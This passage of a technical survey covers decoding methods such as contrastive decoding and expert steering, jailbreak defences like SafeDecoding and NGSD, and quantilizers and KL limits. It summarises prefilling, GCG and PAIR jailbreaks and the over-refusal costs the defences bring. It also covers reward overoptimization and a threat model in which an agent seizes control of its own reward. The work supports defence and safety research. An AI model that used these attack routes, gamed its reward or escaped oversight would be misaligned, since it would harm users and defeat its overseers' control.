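Nucleus sampling, the usual method for such tasks, draws from the smallest set of tokens that holds 95 per cent of the probability. Contrastive decoding matched its variety and stayed on topic better. Human raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. On stories written with the smaller GPT-2 XL, however, raters more often judged nucleus sampling more fluent.

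The scores of existing texts help explain the gain. The expert gave repetitive text a much higher log-likelihood than human text (−0.79 against −3.20 nats per token), but the log-likelihood ratio was higher for human text (0.62) than for repetitive text (0.21).

Li and colleagues then tried every pairing of sizes within the GPT-2 family. The largest expert with the smallest amateur did best. Using the same model in both roles gave very repetitive text, because there was nothing to contrast, and using an amateur larger than the expert gave even worse results. An amateur can also be too weak. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered MAUVE to 0.73 because its mistakes are so crude that they are a poor guide to the expert's. The method also failed on summarisation, where the outputs that a small summariser rates most likely are already good, so penalising them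 lowers the quality.

Within weeks, Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the method with contrastive search, which Su had helped to invent. Contrastive search uses only one model and penalises tokens whose internal representation is too similar to that of an earlier token. Four graders judged outputs for 150 prompts and preferred contrastive search in 65 to 68.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the domain. MAUVE scores were higher for contrastive decoding, at 92 against 84 per cent on news. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE doesn't track human preferences. This weakens the original MAUVE evidence for contrastive decoding, but doesn't affect the human ratings that favoured it over nucleus sampling.

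### Reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis applied the method to problems with correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-65B solved 51.0 per cent with greedy decoding. With a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, it solved 57.7 per cent at $\gamma=0.25$ and 56.8 per cent at $\gamma=0.5$, but only 44.6 per cent at $\gamma=1$. Using a 7-billion-parameter amateur reduced accuracy.

The gains did not extend to the harder MATH benchmark, or to GSM8K when the model had to answer without writing out its steps. Scores on two tests of factual recall fell by about two points. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies whatever the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it cannot help with problems far beyond the expert. They also found less copying from the question, which is consistent with the original idea that the amateur provides examples of shortcuts to avoid.

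A recent variant, *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026), targets one such habit. Models that reason at length before answering often keep checking an answer they have already found. At each step, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the large model's reasoning twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The program subtracts the second set of logits from the first, multiplies the difference by 5, and adds the result to the logits of the large model, Qwen3-32B. At the sampling temperature used in the paper, a token twice as likely under the brief instruction as under the other has its weight multiplied by about 320. A boost that large could promote tokens that are very unlikely under the large model, so the program chooses only among the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the large model's own probability.

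Across seven benchmarks, reasoning became 31 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell from 70.8 to 69.9 per cent, which Luo and Chen describe as unchanged. Most of the removed tokens came after the correct answer had first appeared. Banning words such as "wait" shortened the reasoning less and lowered the score on one mathematics competition by 14 points. The method also shortened the reasoning of two other model families by 25 and 40 per cent, compared with 8 and 14 per cent from asking for brevity in the prompt. This is good evidence that contrastive decoding can remove a specific fault, although this fault was mild and easy to describe in a prompt.

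Running a second model at every step takes time. O'Brien and Lewis estimated only 3.25 per cent more arithmetic, but their expert was over 40 times the size of the amateur. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a fast drafting model proposes several tokens at once, and the expert and amateur then check them together. With 8-billion-parameter experts, this ran 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding, with the same output distribution. Liu and colleagues also found that the log-likelihood ratio of the winning token was within 1.0 of zero at 81.1 per cent of positions. The two models mostly agree, so contrasting them has little effect at most tokens.

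Some researchers avoid the extra computation during generation by using the contrast to make training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) pairs an instruction-tuned model with its pre-trained version as the amateur, and trains other models on the resulting text. *LightReasoner* (2025) also moves the contrast into training, and notes another limit of the original method: the two models must differ greatly in ability.

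### Factual accuracy: gains that did not replicate

Several methods build the amateur from the expert itself. DoLa, an influential one, subtracts an early layer's predictions from the last layer's, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. *PruneCD* (2025) uses a copy of the expert with some layers removed as the amateur.

The original DoLa paper tested only the first Llama family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, Llama 1 7B improved from 26 to 32 per cent and Pythia from 23 to 26. Five models did not change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44 to 39. In the models the paper examined, correct and incorrect answers became likely at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier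 layer's predictions could not distinguish them.

Results have held up even worse for models that describe images, which often mention objects that aren't there. Visual contrastive decoding uses the same model, run on a blurred or noisy copy of the image, as the amateur. This should expose guesses that don't depend on the image. The main evidence for the method came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

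*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) showed that the contrast mostly made the model answer yes more often. On one part of POPE, where the model answered yes too rarely, accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On another, where it already answered yes too often, accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt also raised the score on the first part.

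Other reported gains were measured against plain random sampling. The cut-off removes unlikely tokens, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and greedy decoding makes fewer mistakes on these tasks. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied the cut-off without the contrast to separate the effects of the two. The table gives their scores for invented objects in image captions, where lower is better.

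| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On all three models, results were worse with the contrast than with the cut-off alone. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size on LLaVA, the score was 51.4, better than with the real contrast.

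This criticism does not apply to the gains on GSM8K. O'Brien and Lewis already compared their method with greedy decoding, and when they took a majority vote over many sampled answers, the cut-off alone brought no benefit. The criticism doesn't explain the original results either, since greedy decoding did terribly on long texts. A contrast seems to work when the amateur has more of the fault than the expert. A noisy image did not produce such an amateur, because the model's answers leaned towards "no" instead of towards invented objects.

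### Several amateurs, and amateurs with a chosen fault

A single amateur may show only some of the expert's faults. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, use up to three amateurs and combine them in one of two ways. The first subtracts the average of the amateurs' log-probabilities. The second subtracts a penalty proportional to the number of amateurs that rank a token among their most probable.

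On news, coherence rose from 0.52 with ordinary contrastive decoding to 0.57 with the new method, and diversity rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Human raters preferred the new method for coherence in 57.6 per cent of comparisons and saw no difference in fluency. The new method took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long. Sen and colleagues say that the gains level off at about three amateurs, but their table has no results for more than three.

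The reported penalty strength of 0.1 is also puzzling. With the counting rule, a token that every amateur favours would lose only 0.1 from its log-probability, which could change the choice only between tokens whose expert probabilities are within about 10 per cent of each other. Yet removing this rule supposedly lowered coherence to 0.49, below the score with a single amateur. The 0.1 may be the cut-off instead, for which Li and colleagues used the same letter and value.

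The experiment most relevant to safety replaced one of the three amateurs with a model fine-tuned on informal or toxic comments. On Wikipedia text, a formality score rose from 0.74 to 0.81 with the informal amateur and to 0.83 with the toxic one, while the other scores barely changed. Sen and colleagues did not measure toxicity, so the result shows a change in style but not whether the text became less harmful. A toxic amateur also differs from the expert in size and general ability, so the contrast acts on all these differences at once. Expert and anti-expert pairs isolate the unwanted trait better, because the two small models differ mainly in whether their training text contained it.

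## Steering a large model with small expert models

Developers can fine-tune one copy of a small model on text with a trait they want and another copy on text with the opposite trait. At each token, a program subtracts the second copy's logits from the first's and adds the difference to the generator's logits.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, call the copy with the wanted trait the expert and the other the anti-expert. (In contrastive decoding, "expert" meant the generator. Here it means a small model.) Write $p$ for the generator's next-token probabilities, $q^+$ for the expert's and $q^-$ for the anti-expert's. The new probability of a token $v$ is

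$$\tilde p(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\,w(v)^{\alpha},\qquad w(v)=\frac{q^+(v)}{q^-(v)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is the same as adding $\alpha$ times the difference between the small models' logits to the generator's logits. Other methods keep the formula and compute the weight $w$ differently.

Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is an" and three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Generator | Expert | Anti-expert | Weight | Result, $\alpha=1$ | Result, $\alpha=2$ |
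|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| optimist | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Steering makes the insult rare but leaves "engineer" one and a half times as likely as "optimist", because the small models change both words' probabilities by the same factor.

### The early methods

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, making an expert from the non-toxic comments and an anti-expert from the toxic ones, then used both to steer GPT-2 Large. They drew 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Steering reduced the chance that at least one was toxic from 52.0 to 12.8 per cent, but made the text somewhat less fluent. Experts made from the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity just as much. Generating directly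 from the non-toxic expert gave 46.4 per cent, so the expert was not safe on its own, and the improvement came from contrasting it with the anti-expert. Steering with only the anti-expert, a form of contrastive decoding, gave 19.1 per cent and much less fluent text.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) had already used a single small model trained on labelled text. The program runs this model once with the label "toxic" and once with "non-toxic", then uses Bayes' rule to turn the two likelihoods into the weight $w$, the probability that the text so far, including a candidate token, is non-toxic. If the small model gave "idiot" the probabilities in the table and both labels were equally likely beforehand, the weight would be $0.10/(0.10+0.60)=0.14$, compared with 0.69 for the other two words. On a scale from 1 to 3, human raters put the toxicity of GPT-2 XL at 1.45 without steering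 and at 1.13 to 1.17 with it.

The same researchers showed that the contrast also removes the style of the small model's training data from the output. When a model trained on film reviews wrote positive book passages itself, raters mistook 55 to 61 per cent of them for film reviews. When it only steered GPT-2 XL towards a positive tone, they mistook 2 per cent.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, replaced the small language model with a classifier. It estimates from an unfinished text the probability that the finished text will have the desired trait, and this estimate is the weight. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier would let the method sample exactly from the generator's distribution over texts with the trait, without rejecting any drafts. They tested it on writing second lines for Shakespeare's couplets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded 44 per cent of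 the time, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and zero for the original GPT-2. Yang and Klein state that the method cannot guarantee the trait in every output, because the classifier is approximate and only the 200 most likely tokens are considered.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes proxy-tuning, which uses a small chatbot as the expert and the same model before chat training as the anti-expert. The difference between their outputs approximates the effect of chat training, and proxy-tuning applies that difference to a large model that hasn't been trained for chat. When 7-billion-parameter models steered Llama 2 70B, toxic replies on one test fell from 67.4 per cent to zero, the same as for Meta's 70B chatbot. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, while the chatbot scored 51.8 per cent. The small models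 therefore reproduced the effect of chat training more completely on toxicity than on mathematics. On one set of programming problems, a 13-billion-parameter model steered by a small code model scored 65.7 per cent, less than the 68.9 per cent the code model scored alone.

### SafeDecoding

Later researchers turned this kind of steering against jailbreaks. In *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the expert is a copy of the generator, fine-tuned on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. The method averages probabilities instead of adding logits:

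$$\tilde p(v)\;\propto\;p(v)+\alpha\,\big(q^+(v)-p(v)\big).$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the expert's distribution, and Xu and colleagues use $\alpha=3$, which overshoots it. The program considers only tokens that rank high under both models. It steers only the first two tokens of the reply, and the generator writes the rest alone. It stops so early because a reply that opens with "Sure" usually continues with the harmful answer, while one that opens with "Sorry" usually continues with a refusal.

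On Vicuna 7B, a chatbot with weak safety training, the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak fell from between 40 and 100 per cent to at most 9 per cent. Scores for general helpfulness fell by 1 per cent on Vicuna and 5 per cent on Llama 2, and replies took 3 to 7 per cent longer. However, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the reply contained a stock refusal phrase, so a reply that refused at first and then complied would be recorded as safe. They call such replies rare but report 31 among 250, or about one in eight. A separate harm rating by GPT-4 also fell sharply, so the improvement is real, though the phrase count may overstate it.

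### Speculative decoding

SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the generator. A smaller expert would need less compute, and developers already run small models beside large ones to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

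As Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, when the draft model proposes a token $v$, speculative sampling accepts it with probability $\min\{1,\,p(v)/q(v)\}$, where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model assign to $v$. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max\{0,\,p(v)-q(v)\}$.

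Suppose a cautious draft model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the large model gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Token | Proposed | Accepted | Added as a replacement | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Standard speculative decoding samples from exactly the large model's distribution. For each token, acceptance contributes the smaller of the large model's probability $p$ and the draft model's probability $q$, and replacement contributes whatever $p$ has beyond that. The method therefore adds no safety, however safe the draft model is.

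Smooth-CP-k, the copyright filter with a gradual cutoff, has almost the same acceptance rule as speculative decoding, but with the models' roles reversed. It draws from the generator and draws again after a rejection, so tokens or texts to which only the generator gives high probability stay rare. Speculative decoding instead replaces a rejected token with one to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does, which reintroduces the risky tokens.

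In theory, a malicious draft model cannot do harm through speculative decoding. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers and paired it with an unchanged 3-billion-parameter Llama model that always chose its most likely token. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with an ordinary draft model. In a wider test, about 9 per cent of outputs differed from the large model's own because of rounding, but almost none of the differences changed whether a reply counted as safe. Kadadekar did not test random sampling.

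Changing the acceptance rule does steer the output. Li and colleagues train the draft model on human preferences but compare the large model with the draft model's untrained version when deciding whether to accept. Their target distribution is the large model's probabilities multiplied by the ratio of the trained small model's probabilities to the untrained one's, which is the proxy-tuning formula. (The match at each token is exact only if those products already sum to 1.) With Llama 3 8B, the average score from a model of human preferences rose from 5.63 to 6.14. Choosing the best of ten complete replies reached 6.37 but took over five times as long. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the replies were harmful.

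### Small safety experts

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, combine SafeDecoding with speculative decoding. They trained their expert, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to return to a refusal even after a reply has begun harmfully. TinyLlama also serves as the draft model. The method checks its proposals against a blend of the two models' predictions, so the final output differs from the large model's.

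A fixed blend worked badly because a strength high enough to stop attacks also gave the small model too much influence over mathematics, which it does poorly. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the strength according to how many of every seven tokens the blend accepts from TinyLlama. If it accepts many, the two models mostly agree and the request is probably harmless, so the program steers weakly and mostly keeps to tokens that both models rank high. Frequent disagreement suggests an attack, so the program then steers strongly and admits tokens that either model favours.

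The main test was prefilling, in which an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. With a 20-token opening, Llama 2 13B continued harmfully 32.4 per cent of the time without a defence, 30.6 per cent with SafeDecoding and 5.5 per cent with the new method. SafeDecoding could hardly have helped, since it depends on the opening tokens, which the attacker had already supplied. The new method generated tokens in 71 per cent of the usual time. On Llama 2 7B, wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, rose from 20.0 to only 20.8 per cent with the new method, against 28.4 per cent with SafeDecoding. The 13B model's score for mathematics solutions fell by nearly a fifth, from 32.3 to 26.5, although Wang and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as "largely intact".

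*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same small experts but changes when they intervene. In this method, called NGSD, the generator rates the risk of the request before replying, and the program sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 for risky requests and 0.1 for others. During the reply, the program keeps a decaying running total of the disagreement between the two models and blends in the expert only when the total crosses a threshold. This running total and its threshold are the "single neuron" of the title.

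They also retested the earlier methods on newer models. GCG attacks append an optimised string of characters to the request, and PAIR attacks use a second language model to reword it. The first three columns of results give the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the share of wrong decisions on XSTest, which here includes both harmful and harmless requests.

| Generator | Defence | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling, 20 tokens | School maths accuracy | XSTest errors |
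|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | None | 96% | 76% | 67% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| | SafeDecoding | 0% | 4% | 67% | 10.5% | 25.0% |
| | Speculative | 24% | 28% | 32% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| | NGSD | 4% | 6% | 4% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0% | 10% | 49% | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| | SafeDecoding | 0% | 8% | 46% | 68.7% | 14.9% |
| | Speculative | 0% | 4% | 5% | 69.1% | 31.6% |
| | NGSD | 2% | 2% | 4% | 78.8% | 21.8% |
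| Qwen3 8B | None | 0% | 26% | 3% | 93.2% | 13.6% |
| | SafeDecoding | 2% | 16% | 13% | 82.3% | 22.0% |
| | Speculative | 0% | 22% | 1% | 93.3% | 15.1% |
| | NGSD | 0% | 8% | 1% | 93.3% | 15.8% |

NGSD has the best overall balance, and its advantage over the speculative method is clearest on Vicuna and in mathematics. The GCG and PAIR rates move in steps of 2 points, which suggests that each attack was tested on only 50 prompts, so the small differences mean little. NGSD's drawbacks are also larger than they first appear. On a second set of harmless requests worded to look harmful, NGSD lowered Qwen3's score for handling them properly from 60.0 to 45.1 per cent. Shen and colleagues call the differences in over-refusal on this model marginal, which is hard to accept for a drop of about 15 points.

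SafeDecoding turned out to be fragile. When Shen and colleagues gave it their own small expert, the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna rose from zero to 92 per cent.

All these methods need two models with the same vocabulary, or nearly so. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) remove this restriction in *ALIGNBEAM* by converting the small model's 50 most likely tokens to text and looking up the matching tokens in the large model's vocabulary. The small model, Qwen2.5 3B, steers the opening tokens of three candidate replies, the large model finishes them, and a small judge model picks the safest. Chawla et al. tested the method on five large models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of which had lost much of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them for medicine, finance or mathematics.

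Steering raised the average refusal rate for plainly harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent. On WildJailbreak, whose attacks are longer and better disguised, the average rose by only 1.5 points to 21.0 per cent, and the finance model did worse than without steering. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training refused 40.0 per cent of XSTest requests, up from 5.6 per cent. Accuracy in mathematics and medicine fell by just 0.4 points, but Chawla and colleagues measured this with one candidate reply instead of three, and the medical model scored only 13.1 per cent before steering.

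A simpler baseline makes these results less impressive. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.7 per cent of AdvBench requests when every reply began with a fixed prefix and no second model was used, against 94.4 per cent when it was steered. With the prefix, it also refused slightly more harmless requests, 29 per cent against 26 on one test. Much of the benefit of steering the first few tokens may therefore come from changing how the reply begins, regardless of how that is done.

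When Chawla and colleagues steered six tokens, the mathematics model refused but then gave the harmful answer, as happened with SafeDecoding. They had to steer 20 tokens to prevent this.

### Why added scores give no certificate

Anchored Decoding also blends two models token by token, but it tracks the total divergence so far and adjusts the blend to stay within a limit. Steering with added logits uses a fixed strength $\alpha$ and sets no limit on the divergence, which depends on the generator.

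Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert gives it 0.9. The weight is 1/9 for "Sure" and 9 for "Sorry", so steering at $\alpha=1$ divides the odds of "Sure" by 81.

| Generator's probability of "Sure" | After steering, $\alpha=1$ | After steering, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.015 |
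| 0.9999 | 0.992 | 0.60 |

The shift that nearly eliminates "Sure" when the generator gives it a middling probability has little effect when that probability is close to 1. A jailbreak works by raising that probability, so an attacker who can raise the odds by another factor of 81 cancels the steering. A larger $\alpha$ increases the factor the attacker needs but doesn't rule out the attack, and it damages ordinary replies. The limit was even stricter in Liu and colleagues' toxicity experiments. Their program first kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90 per cent of the generator's probability. If one token alone held that much, it was the only candidate, and no shift could change the outcome.

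The generator's confidence is less of a problem for SafeDecoding's averaging, because with $\alpha=3$ the expert's preference decides the outcome even when the generator gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9999. The method can still fail if the generator ranks "Sorry" too low for it to be a candidate, and it applies only to the first two tokens.

Adding logits can also miss dangerous content that the small models haven't learned. Suppose the next token in a recipe for a poison is the name of a chemical. The generator has learned the name and gives it a probability of 0.9. The expert and anti-expert have not, and both give it 0.001. Their ratio is 1, so the steering doesn't penalise the name. If the other likely tokens also have ratios near 1, the name keeps a probability of about 0.9, which is 900 times the expert's. VALID or Anchored Decoding would count this 900-fold ratio as nearly 10 bits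 of divergence from the reference. A pair of small models can therefore suppress a hostile tone, which both have learned to recognise, more reliably than dangerous information that neither has learned.

Small differences in token probability also multiply over a long reply. If each token of a 200-token harmful text is 1.41 times as likely under the steered model as under the expert, the whole text is about $10^{30}$ times as likely. The formula doesn't stop the program when the total ratio gets this high.

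The risk of an insult also accumulates over a reply. In the first example, setting $\alpha=2$ cut the probability of the insult to about half a per cent. If a reply had 200 independent points with that same probability, the chance of at least one insult would still be about 63 per cent.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) finds a similar divide between whole replies and single tokens. Its method uses a small set of test prompts to choose how heavily to penalise unsafe outputs. When the method chooses among complete replies, this penalty corresponds to the solution of a problem that limits the average cost, not the worst case. When it steers token by token, the same penalty is a heuristic with no exact guarantee. Choosing among complete replies also gave the best results of the methods that don't change the model's weights.

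## Limiting how far an agent may depart from an imitator

An agent trained to maximise a score is harder to constrain than an ordinary language model, because it searches for whatever scores highest within the constraint. This search tends to find any errors in the score. One safeguard is to keep the agent close to a reference model that imitates trusted people, who rarely do anything disastrous.

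### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple version of this in 2015. A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by expected usefulness, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution. For $q=0.01$, a program could approximate this by drawing 10,000 actions from the reference, ranking them, and choosing one of the best 100 at random.

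Suppose a shop uses an agent to raise its sales. The reference model imitates shop managers, who post fake reviews in one decision out of 10,000. The agent's score does not measure honesty, and fake reviews score highest. A maximiser would post them every time. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the top-scoring 1 per cent of the reference model's decisions. Fake reviews make up a hundredth of these, so it posts them 1 per cent of the time.

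Write $\gamma(a)$ for the reference's probability of action $a$ and $P(a)$ for the quantilizer's. An action in the top fraction has $P(a)=\gamma(a)/q$, an action below it has $P(a)=0$, and an action on the boundary falls in between. So $P(a)\le\gamma(a)/q$ for every action, and for any cost $c(a)\ge0$

$$\mathbb{E}_P[c]=\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

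This inequality holds even if nobody knows the cost. If $c$ is 1 for actions in some set $E$ and 0 otherwise, it becomes $P(E)\le\gamma(E)/q$. With $q=0.01$ the factor is $100\approx2^{6.6}$, so this is the general event bound with $k\approx6.6$ bits. A quantilizer also achieves the highest expected score possible when no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely, because it raises the top actions to that limit and gives the rest zero probability.

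MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, also lists weaknesses of quantilizers. They do badly in repeated decisions. Ten separate decisions at $q=0.01$ can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the reference. Keeping that factor at 100 across all ten would require $q=0.63$ for each decision, which is hardly better than imitation. Quantilizers can also do badly when ordinary actions have extreme outcomes. If an investor's usual trades carry huge expected losses offset by equally huge gains, a quantilizer may multiply the losses by 100 without keeping the gains.

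### What a KL penalty limits

Chatbot developers use a looser limit, the KL penalty with weight $\beta$ from the opening section. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of this penalty, explains that it keeps the outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is accurate. It also keeps them coherent, which mattered because the human raters judged only style. The training program adjusted $\beta$ to hold the divergence over 24-token continuations at 6 nats for vivid writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing.

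If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million under the reference, a KL limit of 10 nats still allows the trained model to behave that way about three-quarters of the time. A quantilizer with the same limit, $q=e^{-10}$, could do so at most 2.2 per cent of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training on automatically checked answers, points out that the KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the reward alone determines which one training favours, as *GARDO* (2025) notes for image generators.

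Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from an imperfect reward. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the true score rose and then fell. When they chose the best of $n$ drafts, the true score followed

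$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty. On this curve, the whole gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. Choosing the best of 60,000 drafts used only about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning used far more for a similar improvement. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning didn't raise the true score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

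The outcome also depends on how often the reward is wildly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference (extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare), a model can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the reference. For example, suppose a reward above $t$ has probability $1/t^2$ under the reference. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 10 or more to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds at least as much and requires only 0.00015 nats. If errors in the reward model cause these extremes, the higher average reward doesn't make the model more useful. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it can't raise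 the average of any non-negative quantity by more than a factor of $1/q$.

Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation under a weak KL penalty improves true quality if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Both reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

### Why an uncertain imitator is a weak limit

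So far the reference has stood in for trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a model trained to predict people is a poor substitute for them in unfamiliar situations. (Michael Cohen, the first author, is not the Cohen who proposed the clean-room definition.)

Suppose people never press a certain button, and their imitator, which has never seen the button, gives pressing it a probability of 1 per cent. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.014 bits, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure of prediction. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button. An optimiser that is allowed some divergence from the imitator can raise that 1 per cent much further.

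A more capable imitator would still have this problem, because the evidence doesn't settle what people would do in a new situation. A careful predictor must spread probability over the possibilities and, by Occam's razor, should favour the simpler ones. Cohen and colleagues worry that "get the highest reward by any means" is a simple behaviour.

Their theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator, $\xi$, based on Solomonoff induction. This is a way of predicting that considers every computable process and gives each one a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program for it. Trusted people take the first actions, and an agent then takes over. Let $h$ be the history so far, $U$ the agent's utility function, and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time. For any value $v$ below the best achievable expected utility, there is a policy $\pi$ that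 achieves more than $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d\quad\text{bits},$$

where the divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and $d$ is a constant. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions with the same Bayesian method. The third term is the least intuitive: the search for a good policy needs the number $v\,\xi(h)$ to know when to stop, and one can choose $v$ to make that number simple.

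The proof pairs each program in the mixture with a modified copy. The copy behaves identically until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it. The extra code takes at most $\Delta$ bits, the sum on the right of the inequality, so the copy has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions before $E$, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however much data arrives. When $E$ happens, the copies together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under the optimising policy.

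That last step limits the log-likelihood ratio of every sequence, not only the average. The same policy would therefore satisfy a cap of $\Delta$ bits on the maximum divergence and the bound of a quantilizer with $q=2^{-\Delta}$. A stricter measure of divergence doesn't fix the problem, which lies in the reference.

The theorem's practical relevance depends on the size of $\Delta$. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Even so, writing these in an ordinary programming language would take hundreds or thousands of bits, far more than a budget of 10 to 20 nats (14 to 29 bits), so the theorem doesn't show that budgets of this size fail. It is more worrying for long-lived agents, because $\Delta$ does not grow with the number of remaining actions. An agent allowed 0.1 bits per action can accumulate 1,000 bits over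 10,000 actions by imitating people until something new happens.

More training data hardly helps. It makes some events familiar, but simple new ones keep occurring, such as a step counter reaching a trillion for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The danger also depends on two assumptions outside the theorem. The first is that getting a near-maximal score causes harm, for example because the agent can only do so by seizing control of its own reward. The second is that the agent is capable enough to find a plan that achieves such a score.

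### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in real models, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model without chat training, played the student and also served as the reference for the teacher. After each reply from the student, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

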